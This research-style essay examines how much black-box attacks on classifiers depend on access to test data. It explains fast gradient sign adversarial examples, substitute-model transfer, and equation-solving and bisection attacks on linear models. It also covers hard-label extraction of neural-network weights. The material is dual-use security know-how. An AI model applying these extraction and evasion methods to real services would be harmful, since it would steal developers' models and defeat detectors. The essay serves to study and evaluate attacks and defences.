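# How realistic are black-box attackers who hold the test set? Test-data access compared with synthetic datasets built from a model's labels

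## What a black-box attacker is assumed to know

In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker cannot see the model's parameters or architecture. Usually the attacker can still send the model inputs and read its answers, as any customer of an online image-recognition service can. The model under attack is the target; papers also call it the oracle, the victim or the teacher. It might be a spam filter, a malware detector or a system that reads road signs.

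The term "black-box" describes what an attacker knows about the model but doesn't specify what data the attacker holds, and researchers have made very different assumptions about that data. In a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) count as black-box both an attacker who queries the model and one who has collected a dataset resembling the model's own. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that assumptions about the attacker's knowledge "vary wildly". They sorted the attacks partly by the quality and quantity of data that each one assumes the attacker has.

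### Classifiers and their test sets

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A standard example is sorting images of handwritten digits into ten classes, one for each digit. MNIST, a public collection of such images, has 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, represented by 784 numbers between 0 and 1.

A developer trains a digit classifier by running the training images through it, comparing its output with the correct digits and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. The developer then measures the model's accuracy, which is the share of correct answers it gives on a test set that was not used in training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues explain that this procedure assumes the training images, the test images and the inputs that arrive after deployment all come from one distribution, meaning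 roughly the same mix of handwriting, pens and scanners. Under that assumption, a test set is useful to an attacker because it is a fresh sample, with correct answers, from the population on which the target was trained.

For each image, the classifier computes a confidence score for every class. A hastily written 7 might get 0.91 for "7", 0.06 for "1" and the rest spread over the other digits. Some services return all the scores, some return the top few, and others return only a hard label, which is the name of the highest-scoring class. If smudging a few pixels lowers the score for "7" from 0.91 to 0.88, an attacker who sees the scores can tell that the smudge helped. The hard label would still be "7", so an attacker who sees only the label could not tell. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) allows its attacker only hard labels, on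 the ground that real attackers more often get labels than probabilities.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image that a network misclassifies because of a change people hardly notice. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, people could barely read them, but a classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

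Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to compute such a change, the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and x* the altered one. L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces; it is low when the model gives the correct digit a high score and high otherwise. The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of 784 slopes, one for each pixel, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased. The function sgn keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. The attacker then shifts all the pixels at once by the same amount, ε, each in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives a version with a minus sign, for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer and so lowers the loss for that answer.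 It also notes that the method's inventors designed it for speed, and that it does not find the smallest change that would work.

A linear model shows why such a crude step works. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, and the weights have an average magnitude m. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε × 784 × m. With ε = 0.25, these small changes add up to 196m. Random changes of the same size raise the score at some pixels and lower it at others, so they cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. With ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered MNIST test images wrong, and a maxout network, a type of neural network, got 89.4% wrong. The error rate of a model that only had to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A shift of a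 quarter of the brightness range is visible, but MNIST pixels are close to either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

A black-box attacker can't compute the ∇ₓL in the formula, because that means working backwards through the model's layers using its weights. Hard labels are a poor substitute for the weights, since a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the label, so the measured slope is almost always zero. An attacker who gets confidence scores can estimate the slopes by changing one pixel at a time, but each estimate for one MNIST image takes 785 queries, where a query is one input sent to the target and the answer it returns. Suya and colleagues describe many methods that use fewer queries, including some that work with only hard labels, but these methods generally need new queries for every image they attack.

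### Substitute models and transfer

Alternatively, the attacker can take the gradient from a different model. The attacker trains a substitute model (also called a surrogate or student) to do the same job as the target. The attacker knows the substitute's weights and can therefore apply the fast gradient sign method to it directly, then send the resulting images to the target. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can generate adversarial examples from any number of images without further queries.

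These attacks depend on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) defines transfer as the number of inputs x in a set X of typical inputs for which a second model f′ gives different answers to x and x + δ, where δ is the change computed for each x to mislead the first model f. Dividing this number by the size of X gives a transfer rate.

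An early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows how much an attacker's training data can matter. They split MNIST's training images into two halves of 30,000, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one network on the second, and altered test images to fool each network in turn. With the smallest changes that fooled the original network, 5% to 8% of the examples also fooled a network trained on the other half, compared with an error rate of about 2.5% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the two networks that shared a training half misclassified 96% and 98% of each other's examples, while networks trained on different halves misclassified 22% to 50%. Random noise of that size still caused under 3% errors. The altered images therefore still transferred between networks with no training images in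 common, but much less often, even though both halves came from the same collection.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow repeated the exercise with five disjoint sets of 10,000 MNIST images and several kinds of model. With ε = 0.3, examples made on one logistic regression model (a simple linear classifier) fooled the other logistic regression models more than 94% of the time, and the rate between neural networks was at least 49%. Transfer between different kinds of model varied more. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples made on a logistic regression model, while the neural network misclassified at most 38.27% of the examples from any source model. Every model in both studies was trained on MNIST's own images, so neither study measures how well examples transfer when the attacker's data come from somewhere else.

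Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), examples designed to cause any wrong answer transfer easily to a second model, but examples designed to cause a specific wrong answer rarely produce that answer there. For a detector with only two classes, such as malware and harmless, the two goals are the same.

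Why transfer happens is not settled, but the formula suggests one explanation, since two models with the same pattern of signs in ∇ₓL would produce exactly the same altered image. Papernot, Jha and colleagues compared these patterns for a target and several substitutes across MNIST and found them correlated far beyond chance. For the substitute they examined most closely, agreement was highest at the pixels in the middle of the image, where the digit's strokes are, and it grew as that substitute trained. If this explanation is right, a substitute is useful to the extent that its slopes match the target's on the pixels that matter, and the attacker's training data can help or hinder that match.

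### Four uses of a test set

Test images turn up in four roles in this research, and papers often run the roles together.

The most harmless use of the test set is to measure how well an attack works. Researchers alter the test images, send them to the target and report the share that it gets wrong. Papernot, Jha and colleagues did this with all 10,000 MNIST test images. They also used the test set to check their substitute model's accuracy, and stated that "the adversary does not have access to this full test set". A real attacker would start from an image of their own, such as a cheque they want a bank to misread. Measuring on the test set makes results comparable between papers and doesn't help the attacker.

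In the second role, the attacker uses a few test images as a seed set from which to generate more inputs. The same study gave its attacker 150 MNIST test images. The attacker generated new inputs from these and paired them with the labels that the target returned, which produced a synthetic dataset. A seed set of 150 is only 1.5% of the test set, but the attacker can learn from it what the target's usual inputs look like, including how the digits are centred and how thick the strokes are.

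An attacker may instead send a large part of the test set to the target for labelling, then train the substitute on the labelled images. This attacker does not need to invent inputs, because the test images are realistic digits of the same kind that the target trained on.

The most generous assumption is that the attacker also has the true labels. An attacker with thousands of test images and the correct digit for each can train a substitute without querying the target, so query limits do not prevent this training. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to collect those examples and label them by hand. Papernot, Jha and colleagues objected to earlier attacks for this reason, since many modern systems need tens of thousands of labelled examples and an attacker without them cannot train a substitute this way.

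Only the last three roles give the attacker any data, whether as seeds, a supply of realistic inputs, or a labelled dataset. Suya and colleagues would call all three auxiliary data, meaning data that the attacker holds before the first query. All three also have "complete overlap" with the target's data, whether the attacker holds 150 images or 10,000, because they come from the same distribution. An attack described as one that "uses the MNIST test set" could be using it in any of the four roles, so a reader has to check the description of the experiment to find out which.

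"Test data" can mean either a held-out set of labelled examples or the inputs that users send to a model once it is in service. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) use the second sense in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. When they list test data among the things an attacker needs to fool a model, they mean access to these deployment inputs, which anyone who can submit an image has at least in part. Papernot, Jha and colleagues use both senses of "test" in one paper, calling the period after deployment "the test phase" and taking their seeds from "the MNIST test set".

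### What the attacker wants

Security researchers describe an attacker by a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker's goal affects how much data they need. They may want the target model to misclassify an input they choose, or they may want to copy the target so that they have a model that does the same job without paying to develop it.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two reasons an attacker may train a substitute model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants accuracy, the probability that the substitute gives the correct answer. An attacker on reconnaissance, who is preparing adversarial examples, wants fidelity. For hard labels, fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs on which the substitute and the target give the same label. The two goals conflict on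 inputs that the target mislabels. If the target reads a crossed 7 as a 4, the thief wants the substitute to answer 7, while the attacker on reconnaissance wants it to answer 4.

The attacker's goal also determines which inputs the substitute has to do well on. For a thief, these are ordinary inputs, since the copy will process those. Jagielski and colleagues point out that for adversarial examples the relevant inputs are slightly altered ones, and that ordinary images may be a poor guide to how the target behaves on them.

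The attacker's goal changes how realistic it is to assume they have natural data. Jagielski and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that someone stealing a model has plenty of unlabelled examples, because someone who wants a model that reads digits presumably has digits to read. This reasoning does not apply to someone who wants to get one forged cheque or one piece of malware past a detector. That person needs only that input and a way to find out how the target treats similar inputs. Even for someone stealing a model, the reasoning does not justify assuming access to true labels, since they are copying the model to get labels.

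Two attackers can therefore both count as black-box but have access to very different data. One holds all or much of the benchmark's test set, perhaps with the correct labels. The other starts with few or no examples, creates inputs, records the target's answers and trains a substitute model on the pairs. This attacker must work within a query budget, which is the number of queries it can make before cost, rate limits or detection end the attempt. The question is how much the first attacker's results overstate what the second could achieve for each of the two goals, and which attacker more closely resembles the people who attack deployed systems.

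## Theory: what test data gives an attacker and what queries can replace

An attacker who holds the full MNIST test set has about 1,000 realistic images of each digit, with the correct labels. That is enough to train a substitute on some of the images and check it on the rest without contacting the target. How much the assumption of test-set access overstates an attacker's power depends on which of these advantages an attacker without the test set could get by querying the target.

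Labels are the easiest part of the test data to replace. An attacker with unlabelled images can send them to the target model and record the labels it returns, using one query per image. These labels are better than the true ones for preparing adversarial examples, because the attacker wants a substitute model that agrees with the target, even where the target is wrong.

Queries can also replace the offline check, though each check uses part of the query budget. The attacker keeps some of the queried inputs out of training and counts how often the substitute and the target agree on them. With 1,000 such inputs, a measured agreement of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 20 inputs, the margin is about 10 points. A test set's true labels measure only accuracy, but the accuracies of the two models set a minimum for their agreement. If the target is right on a share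 a of the images and the substitute on a share b, they agree on at least a + b − 1, because they give the same label whenever both are right. This minimum is 96% for two models with 98% accuracy, but only 4% for two models with 52% accuracy.

Queries give an attacker labels, but not the images to label or a description of which images are common. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from K classes carries at most log₂K bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten digits. The label "7" shows that the target classifies an image as a 7, but the attacker must already have the image. This also limits the size and coverage of the attacker's dataset. An attacker can label as many inputs as the query budget allows, but has to find inputs worth labelling in every class, because a substitute trained without any 7s will not learn to predict "7".

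How much test data helps an attacker depends on the task. Anyone can write ten digits on paper and photograph them, but few people can produce a realistic chest X-ray or a typical day of a company's network traffic.

### Why random queries are not enough

An attacker with no realistic images cannot query every possible input, because there are too many. Papernot, Jha and colleagues point out that if an input has M components, each taking one of K values, there are Kᴹ possible inputs. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image were either black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. A billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. With 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images rises to about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

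Sampling images at random avoids the need to try them all, but almost all of the samples look like static rather than digits. Fewer than 2³⁷⁰ images differ from a given black-and-white image of a 7 in at most a tenth of their pixels, so a random image has less than one chance in 2⁴¹⁴ of being among them. Even if people could write digits in 2¹⁰⁰ different ways, a random image would practically never come that close to any of them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues found that substitutes trained on Gaussian noise did not learn, probably because noise does not represent the real inputs.

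The target returns a label for static, but an attacker learns little from that label about how the target classifies digits. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues explain that test accuracy estimates a model's average error over the data distribution. A model can therefore be wrong almost everywhere outside that distribution and still have high test accuracy. A substitute trained on static learns how the target behaves in a region that neither the target's training nor its testing constrained.

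### What chosen inputs reveal about a linear classifier

Random inputs make poor training data, but an attacker who chooses queries for what their answers will reveal can learn things that a test set does not contain. Suppose the target has two input features, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score

s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

It answers "yes" if s is positive and "no" otherwise. The attacker knows that the score is linear but doesn't know the three numbers.

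Suppose first that the service returns a confidence p for "yes", calculated as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is how logistic regression turns a score into a probability. The attacker can reverse this calculation by taking the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals s. Three queries are then enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0067 | −5 | the constant is −5 |
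| (1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | the weight on x₁ is −2 − (−5) = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2689 | −1 | the weight on x₂ is −1 − (−5) = 4 |

The attacker now has an exact copy of the target, and none of the three inputs had to resemble real data. A test set with only true labels, whatever its size, would show where the real classes lie but not where this target's decision boundary is.

This is called an equation-solving attack because each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters. A model with d features has d + 1 parameters and takes d + 1 queries, so a linear classifier that separates two MNIST digits takes 785 queries. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dates the first exact extraction of logistic regression to 2016, the year Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues published *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*.

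The method depends on precise confidences. If the service rounds them to two decimal places, the attacker sees 0.01, 0.12 and 0.27, and calculates weights of about 2.6 and 3.6 and a constant of −4.6. Most of the error comes from the query at (0, 0), where the confidence is so close to zero that rounding changes it by half. Queries nearer the boundary would reduce the error.

With hard labels, the attacker can't calculate the score but can still find where it changes sign. The target returns "no" at (0, 0) and "yes" at (2, 0), so the boundary crosses the x₁ axis between 0 and 2. The attacker queries the midpoint, (1, 0), and gets "no", which leaves the interval from 1 to 2. The next query, at 1.5, also returns "no", and the one after, at 1.75, returns "yes". This procedure, called bisection, halves the interval with each query. After 11 queries the interval is 2/2¹¹ wide, or just under 0.001,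 and it contains the true crossing point, 5/3. Another 11 queries along the x₂ axis find the crossing at 5/4.

Two points fix a line, so the attacker now knows that the boundary is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1, to within the precision of the search. The scale remains unknown, because 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10 give the same label for every input, so the attacker can't reproduce the target's confidence scores. The attacker can still make adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the signs of the slopes, and these are the same at any scale. If the boundary crossed every axis within the searched interval, recovering a 784-pixel linear model at this precision would take about 8,600 queries, fewer than the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set.

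### Choosing inputs compared with receiving them

Bisection is efficient because each query depends on the answers before it. An attacker who could only collect labels for random points between 0 and 2 on the x₁ axis would need about 4,000 points to narrow the boundary's location to an interval 0.001 wide, compared with 11 queries by bisection. Halving that interval would take one more bisection query or another 4,000 random points.

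Learning theorists call this kind of procedure active learning. In a membership query, the learner makes up an input and asks for its label. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea's application to neural networks back to the early 1990s. In 1991 Eric Baum gave an algorithm that used chosen inputs and their labels to learn networks of up to four neurons in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In 1993 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a learner who has a fixed set of labelled inputs and can't ask for more. They proved that deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit such a set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

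Blum and Rivest's result concerns the worst case, in which an adversary picks the examples. Ordinary training on images usually works well, so a test set may still be useful to an attacker. The proof shows, however, that choosing inputs gives an attacker an ability that a test set does not provide.

### Extracting neural networks from labels alone

Many neural networks are made of linear pieces. In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive output, the network acts as a linear function and the boundary between two classes is flat. The boundary usually bends where a neuron switches. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only hard labels can find these bends and calculate the weights from them.

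The attack starts with two random inputs that the target labels differently. The attacker bisects the line between them to find a point on the decision boundary, then follows the boundary until it bends. On each side of the bend, the attacker measures the boundary's tilt by taking a small step off it in one direction, then bisecting along another direction to get back. The attacker repeats this measurement for every input feature.

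The two flat pieces meet in a set of points that lies inside the hyperplane where the neuron switches. (A hyperplane is the equivalent of a plane in many dimensions.) One such set doesn't determine the hyperplane, which could still rotate around it like a door on its hinges. A second bend caused by the same neuron usually determines it, just as two different lines in a plane determine the plane. The hyperplane then gives the neuron's weights up to an unknown multiple, which may be negative.

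To determine the sign, the attacker must find out on which side of the hyperplane the neuron is active. An active neuron affects the layers after it, so the next bend caused by a later layer tends to be closer on the active side. The attacker measures the distance to that bend on both sides and repeats the comparison at many bends. If the bend is closer on the active side only 55% of the time, Carlini and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 comparisons give 99% confidence. Once the attacker knows a layer, they can compute its outputs and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

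This attacker needs no dataset. The attack makes other generous assumptions instead:

- The attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.
- The target accepts any real numbers as input.
- The target calculates with high precision, which in the experiments meant 64-bit numbers.
- Every layer is fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before, and every hidden neuron is a ReLU.

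The second assumption does not hold for an ordinary image service. Such a service accepts files in which each pixel has one of 256 levels, so bisection along a single pixel has to stop after eight steps.

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on a network with four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They had trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 52% of the test photographs correctly. They recovered its weights, but they took several shortcuts unavailable to a real attacker. They read the target's gradients directly instead of estimating them from labels, and they assumed that the attacker had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. The experiment also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, which they estimated at weeks of computation for a simple implementation. They described the result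 as a proof of concept and left a complete black-box attack to others.

A year later, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) questioned the claim of polynomial time. A neuron that is active for practically every input never switches, so it causes no bend for the attacker to find. Its output still affects later layers, and leaving it out introduces errors that can stop the attack. In 20-layer networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the chance of seeing the neurons that switched least often switch at all fell exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed to recover them grew exponentially. Ito and colleagues proposed inferring such a neuron's weights from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy matches the target as long as those neurons stay active.

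Two papers from 2026 showed how to carry out more of the attack with labels alone. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues found a faster way to group bends by neuron, which took about a minute for 2,000 bends, compared with about 847 hours for the earlier method. They also extended the attack to convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter across an image. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo found a way to determine the signs from bends the attacker has already collected, with no extra queries. They then completed what they describe as the first fully black-box extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from hard labels.

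| Attack | Target network | Access used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Fully connected, 935,370 parameters | Labels, gradients and correct earlier layers | Weights of all hidden layers |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Same layer sizes as above | Labels, with gradients for finding bends | First layer and 238 of 256 neurons in the second, up to sign |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | Labels only | Both convolutional layers, with about 2.1 billion queries |
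| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Fully connected, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, about 14,000 parameters | Labels only | All neurons except inactive and almost inactive ones, with 5.3 to 106 billion queries |

The fully black-box results show that chosen queries can completely replace test data, but the attacker needs a very large number of them. At 1,000 queries a second, the extraction by Ito and colleagues that used the fewest queries would take about two months, and the one that used the most would take over three years. At the same rate, an attacker with 10,000 unlabelled test images could label them all in ten seconds. A substitute model trained on those images would only approximate the target, but that may be enough to make adversarial examples that transfer.

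Even these copies may depend on what real inputs look like. Ito and colleagues reported over 98% agreement on 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs. They also used noise to decide which neurons were inactive enough to leave out. A neuron that rarely responds to noise might respond to handwritten digits, so agreement on digits could be lower.

Other work from 2026 tested the remaining assumptions. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover the architecture of small convolutional networks as well as their weights, so the attacker need not know it in advance. The precision requirement is harder to avoid. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic and small or simple networks, and describes them as inapplicable to its own larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit numbers. Biswas and colleagues had access to gradients, internal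 activations and the target's parameters, yet their reconstructions of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

No general formula converts a test set into an equivalent number of queries. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge existing theory insufficient for determining how far an attacker can copy a model under different constraints. The number of queries needed to copy a linear model is small and easy to calculate, but researchers have to measure it for the networks in use today.

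### The case for generous assumptions

Security researchers have good reasons to assume an attacker has more than a typical attacker would. The oldest reason comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. A short key is easier to keep secret and to replace than a whole design. Carlini and colleagues compare a neural network to a cipher, with the parameters as the key. If that comparison holds, the training and test data are part of the design, and a developer should assume that the attacker has them.

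For some systems, the assumption that an attacker has the test data is true. Anyone can download MNIST or CIFAR-10, and a developer who trains a product on public data can't assume an attacker lacks it. Private data can also leak through a careless employee or a break-in. But a break-in that exposes the data may also expose the model file, and then the attacker no longer needs a black-box attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues count an attacker who knows even part of the training data as white-box, meaning one with inside knowledge.

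Generous assumptions also provide an upper bound on risk. Write S(D, q) for the highest success rate that any attack can reach with a dataset D and q queries. An attacker who has the dataset can always ignore it, so

S(D, q) ≥ S(no data, q)

A defence that holds against every attack by the stronger attacker also holds against every attack by the weaker one. A developer who wants to certify a defence should therefore give the attacker the test set.

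The bound compares attackers with the same query budget, so it does not apply to an attacker who has the test set but makes no queries. In the linear example, three queries were enough to copy the target exactly, while true labels alone could not reveal its boundary. Neither attacker can do everything the other can, and a defence that stops one may fail against the other. The bound also concerns the best possible attack. If researchers train one substitute on test data and the attack fails, a query-based attacker with better-chosen inputs may still succeed.

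Upper bounds are much less useful for estimating how likely an attack is to succeed in practice, because that also depends on how many attackers have the data. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack succeeds 90% of the time with the test set and 20% without it, and that one attacker in fifty has data of that quality. The overall success rate is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20%, or about 21%. A paper that reported only the 90% would be correct about its own attacker but would overstate the average risk more than fourfold.

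An upper bound can also put attacks in the wrong order. If attack A succeeds 90% of the time with test data and 10% without it, while attack B succeeds 70% and 60% of the time, a benchmark that supplies test data will rank A first. Yet B is far more dangerous when the attacker has no test data. The same problem affects comparisons of defences. A query limit looks worthless against an attacker who trains offline on labelled test images, but it could stop one who has to get every label from the target.

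## Published attacks that give the attacker target-like data

Test-set access can distort the research record only if published attacks depend on it. The broadest evidence comes from a review by Suya and colleagues, which classifies 164 attacks on image classifiers, published from 2014 to 2023, by four assumptions about the attacker.

Black-box attacks differ in whether they assume the attacker can query the target before sending the final adversarial example. A malware writer may have no way to test a file against the victim's detector, while another attacker may have the model on their own hardware, locked inside an encrypted enclave, and can query it without limit. Attacks also differ in what they assume each query returns, which may be a hard label, confidence scores for the top few classes, or scores for every class.

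The other two assumptions concern the quality and quantity of the attacker's auxiliary data. Quality is whether its distribution overlaps with that of the target's training data not at all, partly or completely, in either the images or the labels. Quantity is either sufficient or insufficient to train a useful model. A handful of face photographs taken with the same camera and background as the target's training photographs would be high in quality but insufficient in quantity.

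### Where the image attacks cluster

These assumptions combine into 24 possible settings. The table below counts the papers that Suya and colleagues list under each one. The counts add up to 176, but this total includes some papers more than once because they appear in several settings.

| Overlap with target's data | Enough to train a model? | No queries | Hard labels | Top scores | All scores |
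|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 14 | 22 | 1 | 27 |
| None | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | No | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | No | 60 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Complete | Yes | 16 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Complete overlap accounts for 107 of the 176 entries, or 61%, and partial overlap for 5. Half of the settings have no entries. The column for top scores has one entry, although Suya and colleagues consider this the kind of output a commercial service is most likely to return. One such service, Clarifai, returns scores for at most 200 classes.

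In most of the 60 papers in the largest group, the attacker has no training images but does have a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained and released. If that model learned from the same kind of data as the target, the attacker benefits from the data without holding it. Suya and colleagues therefore classify these attacks by the data used to train the pretrained model. Of the 107 entries with complete overlap, 71 have it through a pretrained model, while 22 assume that the attacker has enough matching data to train a model. Looking only for attackers who hold a test set would miss most of the attacks that depend on target-like data.

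Pretrained models can save an attacker a lot of queries. Suya and colleagues compared attacks in a setting where the attacker had four pretrained models and the target returned all its scores. The Square Attack, a random search that ignores the pretrained models, fooled the target on every image after an average of 2,317 queries. Suya and colleagues also tried making adversarial examples on the pretrained models first and using the Square Attack only on the images for which transfer failed. This fooled the target on every image too, with an average of 117 queries. The pretrained models were well matched to the target, and the comparison does not show how much of the saving would remain with models trained on different data.

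### The missing middle

The most surprising gap is the empty row for plentiful data with partial overlap, a setting that no attack in the review was designed for. Suya and colleagues think it is perhaps the most relevant setting in practice. An attacker can usually collect many somewhat similar images from the internet or public datasets, but is unlikely to be able to sample from the distribution behind a private training set. For example, someone attacking a medical image classifier might have ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs of everyday things.

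The attacks on either side of this gap can't easily fill it. Methods that assume complete overlap may succeed much less often without it, and methods that use no data leave the attacker's photographs unused. Suya and colleagues also found a lack of experiments that vary the amount of data for the same attack. They recommend that researchers who design an attack for either plentiful or scarce data also compare it with attacks designed for the other.

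Some attacks train a substitute on synthetic data. Suya and colleagues put four papers of this kind under hard labels, complete overlap and insufficient data. The overlap counts as complete because the seed set, though small, comes from the target's own distribution. The synthetic inputs don't count because the classification covers only what the attacker has at the start.

Some image attacks go beyond test-set access and give the attacker the target's training data. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes an "adaptive" attack in which the attacker has at least part of the training set. The attacker discards the correct labels, queries the target for new ones and trains a substitute model on the relabeled images. Another version keeps the original labels. The paper calls the substitute a "synthetic model", although it is trained on real images.

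### A test set split in two: attacks on time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the movement of a wrist. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) attacked time-series classifiers using 42 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection at the University of California, Riverside. They chose sensor, heart, eye-movement and blood-flow recordings because they considered attacks on these a potential security concern. Each dataset has a fixed training set and test set.

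They attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier and a three-layer convolutional network. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new series the label of the closest training series. It measures distance by dynamic time warping, which stretches two series in time to find their best alignment. For example, the series 0, 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 2, 2 differ at two of four steps, but warping aligns them perfectly, so the distance between them is zero. This classifier has no gradient for an attacker to follow.

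The attack proceeded as follows:

1. Karim and colleagues trained the target on the benchmark's training set, which the attacker never saw.
2. They split the test set into two halves with the same balance of classes. The attacker received one half, without its true labels.
3. The attacker sent each series in that half to the target once and recorded the hard label.
4. The attacker trained a substitute, the student, on these pairs. It was always a version of LeNet-5, whatever the target was.
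5. Using the student's gradients, the attacker trained a second network, the generator, to turn any series into an adversarial example.
6. The generator altered series from both halves, and Karim and colleagues checked whether the target's answers changed.

The training loss for the student shows exactly which labels the attacker used:

L = γ · L_target + (1 − γ) · L_true

L_target is low when the student's answers match the target's, and L_true is low when they match the true labels. In the black-box attack, γ = 1, so the L_true term disappears and the true labels don't affect the student.

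The generator takes in a series together with the student's gradient for that series, and puts out an altered series. Its loss also has two parts:

L = β · L_x + L_y

L_x measures how far the altered series is from the original, and L_y measures how far the student's confidence scores are from the scores the attacker wants. The attacker sets those desired scores by raising the chosen wrong class to 1.5 times the current highest score, then rescaling all the scores to add up to 1. Suppose the student gives three classes scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the attacker wants the second class to win. The 0.20 becomes 1.05, and rescaling gives about 0.38, 0.57 and 0.05. The second class now has the highest score and the other two keep their order, which lets the generator succeed with a smaller change. Karim and colleagues tried five values of β, from 0.1 down to 0.00001, with smaller values allowing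 larger changes.

Once trained, the generator needs no more queries and very little computation. Karim and colleagues point out that it could run on a small portable device. The generator also worked on series from the second half of the test set, which neither it nor the student had seen. But both halves came from the same source, so this result does not show whether the generator would work on recordings from another sensor or group of people.

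Karim and colleagues used the true labels only to score the attacks, so the labels gave the attacker no help. An altered series counted as a success if the target classified the original correctly and the altered version differently. They considered counting every changed classification, which would need no true labels, but rejected this as too optimistic.

### How well the attack worked

Karim and colleagues conclude that all 42 datasets were susceptible, but a dataset could count as susceptible after a single success. In the black-box attack on the convolutional network, 15 datasets produced five successes or fewer, and one, Trace, produced none. Five datasets accounted for 72% of the roughly 4,300 successes. These counts are for one chosen wrong class, and choosing another could change them. For Trace, targeting a different class raised the count from zero to one against the convolutional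 network and from zero to nine against the nearest-neighbour classifier.

The discussion contradicts itself about which target was more vulnerable. In one passage, the black-box attack succeeds more often against the convolutional network than against the nearest-neighbour classifier, but in a later passage the convolutional network has the fewest successful attacks. The detailed results support the later passage. The attack succeeded more often against the nearest-neighbour classifier on 32 datasets, less often on seven, and equally often on three.

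Karim and colleagues also ran what they call white-box attacks, which for the convolutional network meant training the generator on the target's own gradients. That attack succeeded about 12,550 times, nearly three times as many as the black-box version. On one set of fetal heart recordings, the number of successes rose from 28 to 915. At least with this student, having half the test set was a poor substitute for having the target's weights.

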